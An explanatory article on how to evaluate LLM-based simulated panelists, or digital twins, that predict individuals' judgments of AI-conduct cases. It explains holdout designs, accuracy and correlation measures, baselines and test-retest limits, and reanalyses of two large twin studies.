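# Testing simulated panelists on new value-laden cases and new people

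## What a simulated panelist is and what can be held out in a test

A simulated panelist is a model that predicts how a particular member of a public panel would judge a case. The panel consists of real people whom a company, government or research team has recruited to give their opinions. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It works from its makers' records about the person, which may range from little more than age and occupation to a long interview and hundreds of earlier answers. Researchers also call such a model a digital twin, persona or agent. An item is a single question that people answer, and a case is an item that describes a situation for them to judge. In AI-conduct cases, people judge how an AI system should behave or whether what it did was acceptable.

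In one value-laden case, a user asks an AI assistant to help word a message to their spouse that keeps a debt hidden. Should the assistant help, help but add a caution, or decline? Some people will think the user's finances are their own business, and others will think the assistant would be taking part in a deception. Experts can't settle this question, so a developer who wants the assistant to act in a way the public accepts has to ask the public.

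### Few judgments, many cases

Developers have started asking people how their models should reply. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and showed each of them 5 to 20 prompts on which the ideal reply is a matter of opinion. Participants ranked four candidate replies to each prompt, producing at most about 20,000 rankings. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more messages than that every second, roughly 29,000, or over 2.5 billion a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Most messages raise no question of values, but even a small fraction of them is far more than any panel could review.

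One way around this is to turn the panel's judgments into general rules. OpenAI did this when it used the rankings to revise its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. But rules leave room for interpretation, as OpenAI points out, and two readers of the same rule may disagree about the hidden debt. The other way is to build a model of each panelist and give those models the further cases.

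Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) make the case for something similar in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. Their agents speak for individual people in discussions of AI policy, and could take part in many more discussions than a person has time for, including some that require technical training or confidential information. Most of the 746 people who tried the system still preferred to take part themselves, and the researchers recommend using it to amplify human input, not replace it. Their agents argue and bargain, whereas a simulated panelist only predicts an answer. In both cases, the claim to represent someone is weak if that person would have answered differently.

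The main reason to model individuals, rather than predict the majority view directly, is that a panel also shows who disagrees, how strongly, and what the verdict would be with different panelists. *Jury Learning* (2022), an early example, predicted the label that each annotator would give to a comment, then averaged the predictions into a jury's verdict. Across 550 real groups of ten annotators, predicted and observed verdicts differed by 0.27 points on average. However, individual errors can cancel out in an average, so a predicted verdict can be accurate even when many of the individual predictions are wrong.

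### The grid of people and cases

The judgments can be arranged in a table with a row for each person and a column for each case. Each entry is one person's judgment of one case, and in practice nearly all entries are blank. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published data from the OpenAI panel in *CoVal*, with 986 prompts left after cleaning. About 1,000 people each judged no more than 20 prompts, so at most about 2% of the entries are filled.

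To test simulated panelists, a researcher hides some of the answers from the model, has the model predict them, and compares its predictions with the real answers. The meaning of the result depends on which answers the researcher hid. A person is known if the model had some of that person's judgments to learn from, and a case is known if the model had some people's judgments of it. People and cases can each be known or new, which gives four combinations, each corresponding to a different use of a panel.

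| | Known case | New case |
|---|---|---|
| Known person | Filling gaps: what would the whole panel have said about a case that only some of its members judged? | Consulting a standing panel: what would the same people say about a case that came up after they went home? |
| New person | Enlarging the panel: what would people from a group that the panel lacks say about the cases already judged? | Convening a new panel: what would people who never took part say about cases that no one has judged? |

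For AI conduct the top right cell matters most, since the supply of new cases never stops.

The same grid applies to any prediction about a pair of things, such as a drug and a protein or a shopper and a product. Statisticians call this pairwise learning. *A Comparative Study of Pairwise Learning Methods based on Kernel Ridge Regression* (Stock, Pahikkala and colleagues, 2018) describes the four settings and warns that confusing them may lead someone to choose the wrong model or misjudge its error. In its example, a system that recommends products well to new users may still do poorly on new products.

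The tests differ in what information the model has. Suppose Ben sits on the panel but never saw the hidden-debt case, while other members did. The model can combine what the others said about the debt with how Ben judged other cases. If no one has judged the hidden-debt case, the model still has Ben's record, but it must work out from the wording alone how people in general will react and which features of the story will matter to Ben. If the case is known but the person is new, the model has the general reaction, but must predict how that person's judgment will compare using only a description of them. When both are new, the model has no judgments of the case and none by the person.

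There would be less to worry about if judgments were additive, that is, if

judgment(person, case) = leniency(person) + acceptability(case).

A tester could then check the two terms separately and add them up. But additivity implies that if Ana is more permissive than Ben about the hidden debt, she is more permissive than Ben about every other case too. Karmitsa, Pahikkala and Airola (2026), in *Scalable Pairwise Kernel Learning with Stochastic Vec Trick*, make this point about drugs and their targets, where such a uniform ordering is rare. It seems no more likely for people, since someone may be relaxed about secrets within a marriage and very strict about lies to strangers. Karmitsa and colleagues add that the dominant methods of pairwise learning are mostly used for filling gaps, and that their performance when both members of a pair are new remains limited and not well studied. A language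 model has an advantage over those methods because its training text is full of people arguing about debts and spouses, but testing is needed to show whether that advantage is large enough.

There is direct evidence that success in predicting how familiar people judge new cases does not transfer to new people. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, on ratings of texts for qualities such as offensiveness, politeness and safety. The data covered 2,614 annotators and 21,632 texts. When the test used new texts but familiar annotators, adding each annotator's identification number to the input greatly improved the predictions, and adding age, gender, race and education improved them somewhat. When the test used annotators absent from training, both gains almost disappeared. The identification numbers could not help there, because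 an unfamiliar number carries no information. The demographic result is more surprising. The researchers traced it to annotators with a rare combination of attributes, whose descriptions had effectively identified them as individuals. The model is old and small by current standards. A stronger one might infer more from a description, but it could not learn the habits of a person it has no data on.

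It is then good practice to report the cells separately. Hitzig and colleagues did so in a follow-up in which 685 returning participants and 297 new ones ranked new replies to 140 of the old prompts. They tested scores computed from criteria the first panel had written, not simulated panelists, and the higher-scoring reply won a little over 60% of comparisons in both groups. Because the study reused old prompts, it provides little evidence about new ones.

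Both cases and people can be new to different degrees. If the user's secret were a gambling loss instead of a debt, the case would be new only in its details. A case in which an AI agent moves a couple's savings between accounts without asking either of them is different in kind, and it is out-of-distribution if the data used to build the model contained nothing like it. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) found that some researchers extend results from such tests to the same game with a different number of rounds, while others extend them to any experiment that can be described in words. A person who is absent from the training data may still be well documented if the model is given a two-hour interview with them when it makes its prediction.

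### Three measures and a baseline

Exact-match accuracy is the share of predictions that match the person's actual answer exactly. On a graded scale, it makes sense to give partial credit for near misses. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) does this by dividing the average error by the range of the scale and subtracting the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicts 6, the error is 1, the range is 6, and the accuracy is 0.833.

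Correlation across people within one item measures whether the model puts people in the right order. In the hidden-debt case, an answer counts as 0 for decline, 1 for help with a caution and 2 for help. The measure is the correlation between predicted and actual answers over all the people who judged that case. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the answers and about 0 if they are unrelated. If the model predicts the same answer for everyone, the correlation is undefined because the predictions don't vary.

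Distance between answer distributions ignores who said what and compares only the shares of each answer. The simplest version is total variation distance:

distance = ½ × (sum over the possible answers of |predicted share − actual share|).

It runs from 0, when the shares are the same, to 1, when they do not overlap. Other measures, such as the Wasserstein distance, also account for how far apart the answers are, so mistaking "decline" for "help" counts as a larger error than mistaking "caution" for "help".

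An invented panel of four shows how these differ. Besides the hidden debt, its members judge two other cases. In one, a user wants a glowing review of a restaurant they have never visited. In the other, a user wants a polite letter asking the landlord for another week to pay the rent. "Caution" means helping but adding a caution.

| Person | Hidden debt | False review | Late rent |
|---|---|---|---|
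| Ana | help | caution | help |
| Ben | caution | decline | help |
| Chloe | caution | decline | help |
| Dev | caution | decline | caution |
| Most common answer | caution | decline | help |

The most-common-answer baseline predicts the bottom row for everyone. It is right in 9 of 12 entries (75%), although it contains no information about Ana, Ben, Chloe or Dev.

Another set of simulated panelists might get all three minority answers right but make three other mistakes. It predicts that Dev would decline the debt request, Chloe would accept the review with a caution, and Ben would want a caution on the rent letter. Its accuracy is also 75%, but its correlations across people are 0.82 for the debt and 0.58 for each of the other two cases, while the baseline has none. Pooling all twelve entries into a single correlation would hide this difference. The baseline would then score 0.81 and the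 simulated panelists 0.78, because the pooled figure mostly reflects that people approve of rent letters and disapprove of false reviews.

Distance can also make predictions look better than they are. For example, a simulation could swap Ana's and Ben's answers on the hidden debt, so that Ben helps and Ana wants a caution, and get Chloe and Dev right. The predicted shares would match the real ones, so the distance would be 0, although half the individual predictions would be wrong.

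This danger extends beyond toy examples. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reviewed 52 empirical papers that apply such predictions. Only 6 compared the predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, and none of those 6 reported a comparison with the item mean, which is the average human answer to an item, used as the prediction for everyone. Ahn and colleagues made that comparison on four public datasets, and in all of them the item mean predicted answers better than the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. They therefore split each answer into the item mean and the person's deviation from it.

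A fair objection to the baseline is that it needs human answers to the case being tested, and nobody has those for a new case. A model that could forecast the most common answer to the hidden-debt case before anyone had judged it would be useful to a developer, even if it treated all panelists alike. The right comparison therefore depends on the claim. Someone who claims to forecast the public's overall verdict on new cases needs accurate averages or shares, and can compare the model with a version of itself that receives no information about the panelists. Someone who claims that the model stands in for Ben is making a stronger claim, and should have to show that the model predicts his answers better than the most common answer does.

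### Retests, drift and contamination

People do not always give the same answer when asked the same item again. How often they do is called test-retest agreement, and it limits how well any model can be expected to match them.

Opinions also drift, meaning that what people think really changes between when researchers collected the model's data and when someone uses the model. OpenAI concedes that its methods do not yet capture how people's principles shift over time.

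Contamination is the presence of the test items or their results in a model's training data. It inflates the model's score on those items, so the score overstates how well the model will do on others. Outsiders can seldom rule it out because the makers of the largest commercial models typically do not release their training data. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies in which only one tested its models on novel scenarios. The cleanest remedy is a prospective test, in which researchers record the model's predictions before any human answers exist. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) did this for 22 new questions in a local survey.

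## Interview-based simulations of 1,052 Americans and the test-retest ceiling

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built simulations of 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They compared how often each simulation gave the same answer as its person with how often the person gave the same answer again two weeks later. The first version of the paper, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, reported that the simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people did themselves.

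People still quote the 85% figure. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) treats it as the strongest evidence available that a model can match a particular person, but warns that it is a ratio, not a raw agreement rate. On the questions Park and colleagues now use, the first version's simulations were right about 66% of the time.

The revised version replaces GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5, a more recent model from Anthropic, and reports raw accuracy alongside test-retest agreement. Three of the researchers cofounded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, after they had designed the study and collected the data.

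### What the model knew about each person

A survey firm recruited the participants to resemble the adult population in age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which read out questions from the American Voices Project, an existing interview study, and made up its own follow-up questions. The script starts with the person's life story and goes on to family, neighborhood, police, politics, health, religion and money. Participants spoke an average of about 6,500 words.

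The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), which has tracked Americans' attitudes and circumstances since 1972. They also filled in a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five short experiments. About two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

To make a prediction, the researchers gave Claude some material about the person and up to four questions, and asked it to answer as that person had. They tried five kinds of material:

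- five demographic facts (age, gender, race, ideology and party)
- a short self-description
- the person's other survey answers
- the interview transcript
- the transcript and the other survey answers together

The model received no other participant's answers in any of these conditions.

Some GSS questions nearly repeat questions from the interview. For example, both include a question about whether the person's mother worked for pay while the person was growing up, so a model that answers it correctly on the GSS has only copied the interview answer. The researchers therefore used a language model to check all 54,694 pairs of GSS and interview questions for duplicates, had people review the pairs it flagged, and removed 27 of the 177 GSS questions from the test. If those questions had stayed in, the interview simulations would have scored 72.4% instead of 69.4%.

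Even without duplicates, the remaining 150 questions are not new in the way an AI-conduct case is. According to Claude's labels for 200 participants, the transcript states the answer to about 10% of a person's questions, and states or implies it for 41%. For example, a participant who mentions 17 years on disability benefits strongly implies that they have no supervisor at work. The survey material also contains questions closely related to the tested ones. When the model predicts what someone thinks of sex before marriage, its input includes their view of sex between teenagers aged 14 to 16. And because the GSS is public and decades old, Claude may well have seen its questions and results in training.

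### Accuracy on the General Social Survey

Random guessing gets 35% of the answers right. The table gives the other results, with two ways of relating them to the retest.

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Accuracy ÷ retest | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
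| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model, interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The third column is normalized accuracy, the measure behind the old headline. The best of the Claude simulations scores 72.8 / 79.5 = 92%, but the most-common-answer baseline already scores 59.3 / 79.5 = 75%. The top of the scale is more or less sensible, but zero should correspond to the baseline's score.

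The last column moves the zero to the most-common-answer baseline:

share of gap closed = (accuracy − baseline) / (retest agreement − baseline).

For interview and survey answers together, this is (72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 13.5 / 20.2 = 67%. For demographics, it is 1.1 / 20.2 = 5%. The gap between the two kinds of simulation is therefore much larger on this measure than on normalized accuracy, where they score 92% and 76%.

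Another check in the study supports this reading. Park and colleagues ran the model with no information about the person and compared the answers of this generic respondent with those of the simulations. The demographic simulations agreed with the generic respondent 75% of the time but with their own person only 61% of the time. Simulations given the interview and survey answers agreed with the generic respondent 64% of the time and with their own person 73% of the time.

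A small part of each interview provides much of the benefit. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of the text, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, still well above that of simulations based on demographics.

The full material improved accuracy less on social and moral attitudes than on facts and behavior, and the average over 150 questions doesn't show this difference. On facts and behavior, it raised accuracy from 65% with demographics to 81%, against a retest of 85%, or 16 of the 20 available points. On social and moral attitudes, it raised accuracy from 61% to 69%, against a retest of 79%, or 8 of 18 points. The interview states the person's answer to only about 1% of the moral and social questions, and states or implies it for 24%. Other survey answers predicted these attitudes better, with 68% accuracy against 65% for the interview alone. A team that wants to simulate moral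 judgments would probably do better collecting moral judgments than life stories, although both together did best.

### The fine-tuned model had seen the questions

The 75.2% in the table comes from a different kind of test. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model that anyone can download, on participants' answers to the test questions themselves. They split the participants into five groups, trained the model on four, predicted the answers of the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The model that predicted Ana's answers was therefore not trained on them, but it was trained on around 840 other people's answers to the same questions, along with their interviews and other survey answers.

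So this model was tested on held-out participants but not on held-out items. Its score is relevant to enlarging a panel that has already judged a case, but provides little evidence about a case that no one has judged. Without the training, the same model scored 69.0% on the same material. With the training but only demographic information, it scored 62.2%. Other people's answers helped most when the model also had detailed information about the person.

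Decision trees, a simpler and standard statistical technique, give an idea of how much those other answers help. The researchers trained them to predict a person's answer to each question from that person's other survey answers and demographics. With 25 people's answers to the question, the trees reached 57.6%, below the most-common-answer baseline. With 200 they reached 69.8%, about the same as the interview simulations, and with all 841 they reached 72.6%, matching Claude's best result.

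The study's strongest argument for simulated panelists on new cases is that Claude, with no participants' answers to the question, did as well as a conventional method that had hundreds of them. The argument would be stronger if the questions had been new to Claude.

If a public survey has already asked a question, there may be no need to simulate the overall result. On 132 questions that the 2022 GSS also covers, the GSS answer shares were closer to the participants' than any simulation's were. The total variation distance was 0.07 for the GSS and 0.11 for Claude with the full material. The simulations also linked people's attitudes too closely to their ideology. The average correlation between the two was 0.26 among the participants, 0.38 in the simulations with the full material and 0.57 in those with demographics. A simulated panel would therefore tend to show a public more divided by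 ideology than the real one.

### Economic games and changed details

Richer material did not help with the economic games. In one, participants divided $5 between themselves and a stranger. In another, they decided how much of $3 to send to a partner, who received three times that amount and could return some of it. With all choices put on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for simulations given demographics and 0.29 for those given interview and survey answers, a difference chance could easily explain. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and using participants' own retest choices gave 0.21. The fine-tuned model reduced the error to 0.24, but only by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

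Pooling inflates the correlations here as well. Across a person's five choices, the correlation is 0.45 for the simulations with the full material and 0.90 for the retest, mostly because people give up more money in some games than in others. Within a single game, the average correlation drops to 0.11 for the simulations and 0.44 for the retest.

Two hours of conversation gave the model little useful information because no transcript stated how the person would play, and Claude found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. The simulations therefore stayed near the model's default. In the trust game, Claude sent half the money when it had no information about anyone and 52% on average when it had the full material, while participants sent 68%.

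AI-conduct cases may resemble the games in this respect. The interview script contains no questions about AI, so the model would have to infer a person's answers from their views on other matters. It might do better on these cases than on the games, since cases about deception or privacy touch on attitudes that people talk about. The study included no such cases, so we can't tell.

The five experiments matter here because they varied the details of a situation. In one, participants read about a nursing-home employee who had switched patients' medications, either on purpose or by accident. Both people and simulations were more eager to assign blame when the switch was intentional, but the effect was about twice as large in the simulations with the full material. Across the five experiments, these simulations overstated effects by a median factor of 4.9. They ranked the effects well, with a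 correlation of 0.92, though five experiments are very few for a correlation. A developer who used simulated panelists to test whether a detail of an AI-conduct case matters could therefore get the direction of the effect right but badly overestimate its size.

### Why test-retest agreement is not an upper limit

The 79.5% figure may seem like the best any model could do, since it is hard to see how a model could predict people better than they predict themselves.

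Quite easily, as it turns out. Suppose that Ben, whenever someone asks him about the hidden debt, answers "caution" 80% of the time and "help" 20% of the time, independently on each occasion. The probability that two of his answers agree is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

A model that always predicts "caution" is right 80% of the time. Its normalized accuracy is 0.80 / 0.68 = 118%.

This holds in general. If a person gives answer *k* with probability *p*ₖ, and the largest of these probabilities is *p*max, then

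retest agreement = Σ *p*ₖ² ≤ *p*max × Σ *p*ₖ = *p*max.

The right-hand side is the accuracy of always predicting the person's most frequent answer. Retest agreement equals it only if the person always gives the same answer or chooses among several with equal probability. Otherwise a model can score higher than the retest, because the person's answer can vary in both sessions, while the model can make the same prediction every time.

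Retest agreement on the 52 GSS questions with two options was 88.4%, which puts the highest accuracy a model could reach between 88.4% and 93.8%. The limit is highest if everyone wavers equally on every question. Each person then gives their favorite answer with a probability *p* that satisfies *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.884, so *p* = 93.8%, and a perfect model would be right that often. The limit is lowest if 76.8% of answers never change and people choose the other 23.2% at random. A perfect model would get half of the random answers right on average, so the limit is 76.8 + 11.6 = 88.4%. Two waves of answers aren't enough to determine where people fall between these extremes. That would require asking each person the same question many times.

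If the limit for all 150 questions were 84.5%, five points above the retest, Claude's best simulations would have closed 54% of the gap (13.5 / 25.2) instead of 67%.

The same arithmetic helps explain the progress from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5. When run twice on the same questions, GPT-4o's interview simulations gave the same answer 79% of the time, about as often as people do, and Claude's did so 96% of the time. Claude was also 3.5 to 4.5 points more accurate than GPT-4o. But its lead was about as large with demographics alone as with the full material, and on the GSS the difference was no longer detectable after correcting for inconsistency in both people and models. So at least part of the improvement seems to come from steadier answers rather than better knowledge of the individuals. A model that answered for Ben with his own 80/20 mixture would match him 68% of the time, and it could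 gain 12 points by always choosing his more likely answer.

Simulations can be as accurate as the retest without identifying the people who disagree with the majority. On a GSS question about police conduct, the GPT-4o simulations matched 94% of participants' answers, and their normalized accuracy was 1.0, equal to the retest. But the correlation between predicted and actual answers was −0.01.

### The limit for correlations

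Correlations need a different calculation. Suppose that each person's answer is a stable view plus random noise, and that the noise is independent each time. The reliability of the answers is the share of their variance that comes from the stable views:

reliability = variance(stable view) / variance(answer).

If nothing else changes between the two waves, the correlation between them estimates this reliability. Now take a model that knows every person's stable view exactly. Its correlation with a single set of answers is

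standard deviation(stable view) / standard deviation(answer) = √reliability.

The square root appears because noise weakens a test-retest correlation twice, once in each wave, but weakens the perfect model's correlation only once. With a retest correlation of 0.44, as in the economic games, a model can therefore reach at most 0.66.

On GSS questions with graded answers, the retest correlation between the opinions underlying the answers was an estimated 0.76, so the limit is √0.76 = 0.87. Claude with the full material reached 0.64 on the same measure, or 73% of the limit. Dividing by the retest correlation instead would overstate this as 84%. Park and colleagues report 0.74 because they use Spearman's correction, the standard method, which also corrects for the small differences between runs of the model. It divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the participants'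 and the model's reliabilities.

The researchers' older normalized figures divide by the retest correlation, which can make them misleading. On the personality questionnaire, Claude's average correlation was 0.86 and the retest's was 0.95, yet the normalized value is 1.00. This is probably because the researchers divide person by person before averaging, so people whose retest was poor can have very large ratios. It is safer to show the two correlations side by side, as the main text of the revised version does.

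### How long to wait before the retest

These calculations assume that the second answer is independent of the first and that the person's view has stayed the same. Waiting longer makes the first assumption more plausible and the second less so. Agreement rises if people remember their earlier answer and repeat it, and falls if they have changed their minds.

Participants seem to have remembered some of their answers from two weeks earlier. Park and colleagues compared their retest with estimates by Hout and Hastings, who used GSS panels that answered three times at two-year intervals, which makes it possible to separate noise from real change. Across the 131 questions in both studies, the average reliability in the panels was 0.73, while the two-week retest correlation was 0.81. Without memory, the two-week figure should have been no higher than the reliability, since real change could only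 reduce it. It was higher for 108 of the 131 questions, and much higher for attitudes to gender and family (0.75 against 0.57). Memory is one explanation, though the online format may also have made people more consistent.

Park and colleagues conclude that their retest is, if anything, a demanding benchmark. That is fair if we consider only participants' memory of their earlier answers. But participants also waver, which makes the retest easier for a steady model to beat, and the study can't show which effect is larger.

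The interval between waves also affects normalized accuracy, even if the model stays the same. If the researchers had waited a year and agreement had fallen to 75%, the same predictions of the same first-wave answers would have scored 72.8 / 75 = 97%. A developer could report a better simulation just by waiting longer, so a normalized figure means little without the interval.

The right interval between test and retest depends on the purpose. Measuring how noisy people's answers are requires a gap long enough for them to forget what they said but short enough that few have changed their minds. Stories are probably easier to remember than survey questions, so a panel that judges cases may need more than two weeks, and the stability of moral judgments needs to be measured separately. Testing how well a simulation will serve a standing panel requires comparing its predictions with answers that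 people give later, around the time the developer would use them.

The second wave allows a small version of that test. Claude's accuracy with the full material fell from 72.8% against the first-wave answers to 70.7% against the answers participants gave two weeks later. With demographics, it hardly changed (60.4% to 60.3%). The survey answers in the full material came from the same sitting as the first-wave answers, so they may have reflected the person's mood that day or how they were using the answer scales. The 70.7% figure is therefore more relevant to simulating panelists after their session has ended.

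## Digital twins of 2,058 Americans in new studies

The General Social Survey has been public for decades, so good predictions of its answers tell us little about how well simulated panelists would predict answers on new cases. A group based at Columbia University came closer to testing this by building a simulated panelist, or digital twin, of each of 2,058 Americans and then inviting the same people back for 19 new studies.

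In the original test, the twins were 88% as accurate as people's own repeat answers. But in the new studies, the average correlation between the twins' and people's answers to the same item was only 0.20, and the twins were barely more accurate than a model with no information about the person. Ahn and colleagues' reanalysis of both datasets explains this apparent discrepancy and gives a fairly precise idea of what the twins miss.

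### The original test

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) describe the first dataset, Twin-2K-500, in *Database Report*. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and aimed for a sample that matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. The four survey waves ran from late January to early March 2025 and took each participant about 2.4 hours in total. Of the 2,509 people who finished the first wave, 2,058 finished all four.

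The first three waves contained 500 questions. Most came from established tests: 279 on personality, 85 on cognitive ability and 34 on economic preferences such as patience and willingness to take risks. Another 14 covered demographics. The remaining 88 served as the test: 48 came from 16 well-known experiments on biases in judgment, and 40 asked whether the person would buy a certain product at a certain price. The fourth wave repeated all 88 so the researchers could measure test-retest agreement.

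To build a twin, Toubia and colleagues gave a person's answers to the other 412 questions to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked it to answer the 88 as that person would. The twins' average accuracy was 71.7%, with partial credit for near misses. Random guessing scored 59.2%, and people's own repeat answers scored 81.7%. The 88% figure is 71.7 divided by 81.7.

The twins did less well at matching the overall results of the experiments, reproducing only about half of the effects that appeared in people. Some failures occurred because the twins were more accurate than people on factual questions. One experiment mentioned a high or a low number before asking how many African countries belong to the United Nations, to test whether the number swayed the estimate. About 10% of people gave the correct answer, 54, compared with 98.8% of the twins. Other failures seem more like a difference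 in values. When asked whether they would take a vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a flu that kills 10% of the people it infects, about 45% of people refused, compared with 4% of twins.

### New questions for the same people

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 19 follow-up studies, run from April to June 2025. Of the original participants, 1,784 took part in at least one. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The researchers registered these outcomes and their measures of performance in advance. Each twin now had all of its person's answers from Twin-2K-500.

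This is a test on known people and new cases, the combination that matters most for AI conduct. Contamination is also less of a worry than with the GSS. The researchers used a version of GPT-4.1 from 14 April 2025, so its training data could hardly have contained answers people gave that spring. But some of the studies followed published experiments, and this seems to have made a difference. The twins showed a strong default effect (people's tendency to stay with whatever option is preselected) in a classic experiment, but failed to reproduce it in a newly designed one. Simulated panelists may likewise look better on cases that resemble famous dilemmas than on cases nobody has written about.

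The researchers compared the full twins with versions of the model that had less information:

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Average correlation within an item |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Most of the accuracy came without any personal information. Demographics added 0.012, and answers to nearly 500 further questions added 0.002, a difference that chance could easily explain. (The correlation without personal information is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

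The full record helped more with the correlations, but a correlation of 0.197 is still low. Peng and colleagues point out that it is about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence.

The researchers use an example to show how the correlation could improve when accuracy didn't. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Twins based on demographics predict 3 for both, so each prediction is off by 1. Twins based on the full record predict 3 and 5, which are also off by 1 but put the two people in the right order.

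Peng's team also tried the more recent GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but got the best overall results from GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, a setting at which the model gives its most likely answer instead of picking one partly at random. That raised the correlation only to 0.232. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones might do better, but these results give little reason to expect that from general progress alone.

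### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins' answers depart from people's:

- Insufficient individuation: the twins are too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- Stereotyping: the twins rely heavily on demographics. Their answers were closer to those of twins based on demographics alone than to those of the people themselves.
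- Representation bias: the twins are more accurate for some groups, including people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
- Ideological biases: the twins lean in particular directions. They had more trust in other people than the participants did, and more favorable views of technology.
- Hyper-rationality: the twins are too knowledgeable and too logical. In questions with a correct answer, for example, they tended to know it.

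The evidence for the first two is less clear-cut than it looks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full twins' answers differed on average by 0.175 from those of the model with no personal information, by 0.132 from those of the demographic twins and by 0.252 from people's. But people's answers contain noise that even a perfect twin couldn't predict. When people answered the same questions twice in Twin-2K-500, their two answers differed by about 0.18 on average, though these weren't the questions used in the follow-up studies. People answered each question only once in the follow-up studies, so it is unclear how much of the 0.252 a better twin could have removed.

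Park and colleagues' richer simulations did better on the first benchmark, probably largely because their material was more closely related to the test questions.

The twins' favorable view of technology is the most worrying of the five for AI-conduct cases. The twins were more accepting of algorithms in hiring than the people they were modeled on, and found targeted advertising less intrusive. But their answers correlated more strongly than usual with those people's answers on questions about dealings with technology. A simulated panel might therefore be relatively good at ranking people by how tolerant they are of an AI system's behavior, while overstating everyone's tolerance.

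### Why both sets of figures can be right

The 88% is based on accuracy, which can be high even if a twin only gives the answers that people in general would give. The 0.20 is a correlation within items, which depends on how well the twins distinguish one person from another.

Toubia's team did not compare its twins with a baseline that gives everyone the average answer to each question. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the test, this baseline scored 75.6%, the twins 72.7% (slightly different from the published score) and people's repeat answers 81.6%. The twins therefore reached 89% of the repeat answers' score, and the baseline 93%.

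Twins built with six other models struggled to tell people apart even on the original questions. Zhang and Ma (2026) tested them in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* and found average accuracy between 67.8% and 72.0% on the 17 tasks in Twin-2K-500, much as before. Yet most correlations within an item were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than random guessing would give. Correlations across one person's answers to different items were much higher, because they also reflect which items get high answers from everyone.

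### Taking an answer apart

Ahn and colleagues split each answer in three steps:

answer = item mean + individual deviation

individual deviation = stable signal + noise

stable signal = person signal + person-by-item signal.

The stable signal is the part of the deviation that would recur if the person answered again, and the rest is noise. The person signal is a person's average stable deviation over all items, such as a general leniency. The person-by-item signal is the remainder of the stable signal, which is how the person differs from others on a specific item beyond that average.

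Suppose three people rate how acceptable it is for an AI assistant to help with each of three requests, on a scale from 0 to 100. A month later, they rate the same requests again.

| Person | Hidden debt | False review | Late rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 75, then 65 | 20, then 10 | 70, then 90 |
| Ben | 35, then 25 | 30, then 30 | 95, then 85 |
| Chloe | 40, then 60 | 10, then 20 | 75, then 65 |
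| Item mean, both times | 50 | 20 | 80 |

Ana's first rating of the hidden debt is 75, which is 25 above the item mean. Her two ratings average 70, or 20 above the mean, so her stable signal is +20 and the other +5 is noise. Her stable deviations on the three requests are +20, −5 and 0, with an average of +5. This is her person signal: she is slightly more lenient than the others overall. That leaves +15 as the person-by-item signal, her particular leniency about the debt. Altogether,

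75 = 50 (item mean) + 5 (person signal) + 15 (person-by-item signal) + 5 (noise).

Ben's stable deviations are −20, +10 and +10, so his person signal is 0. It would be correct to describe him as neither strict nor lenient, but someone using only that description would predict the item mean every time and miss his objection to hiding the debt and his tolerance of the other two requests.

We can measure how much each part matters by squaring its values and adding them up over the nine first ratings. The person signal comes to 150, the person-by-item signal to 1,000 and noise to 350, or 10%, 67% and 23% of the total. The noise in this example cancels exactly between the two ratings, which doesn't happen in real data, so Ahn's team estimated the shares with a statistical model.

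They used 49 items from Twin-2K-500 with ordered answer scales, which people had answered twice, typically about four weeks apart. These are the shares of the variance in individual deviations:

| Part of the deviation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% |
| Person signal | 6.4% |
| Noise | 38.8% |

The stable signal is 54.8% + 6.4% = 61.2% of the variance, and about nine tenths of it is specific to the item. If judgments were additive, the person-by-item signal would be zero.

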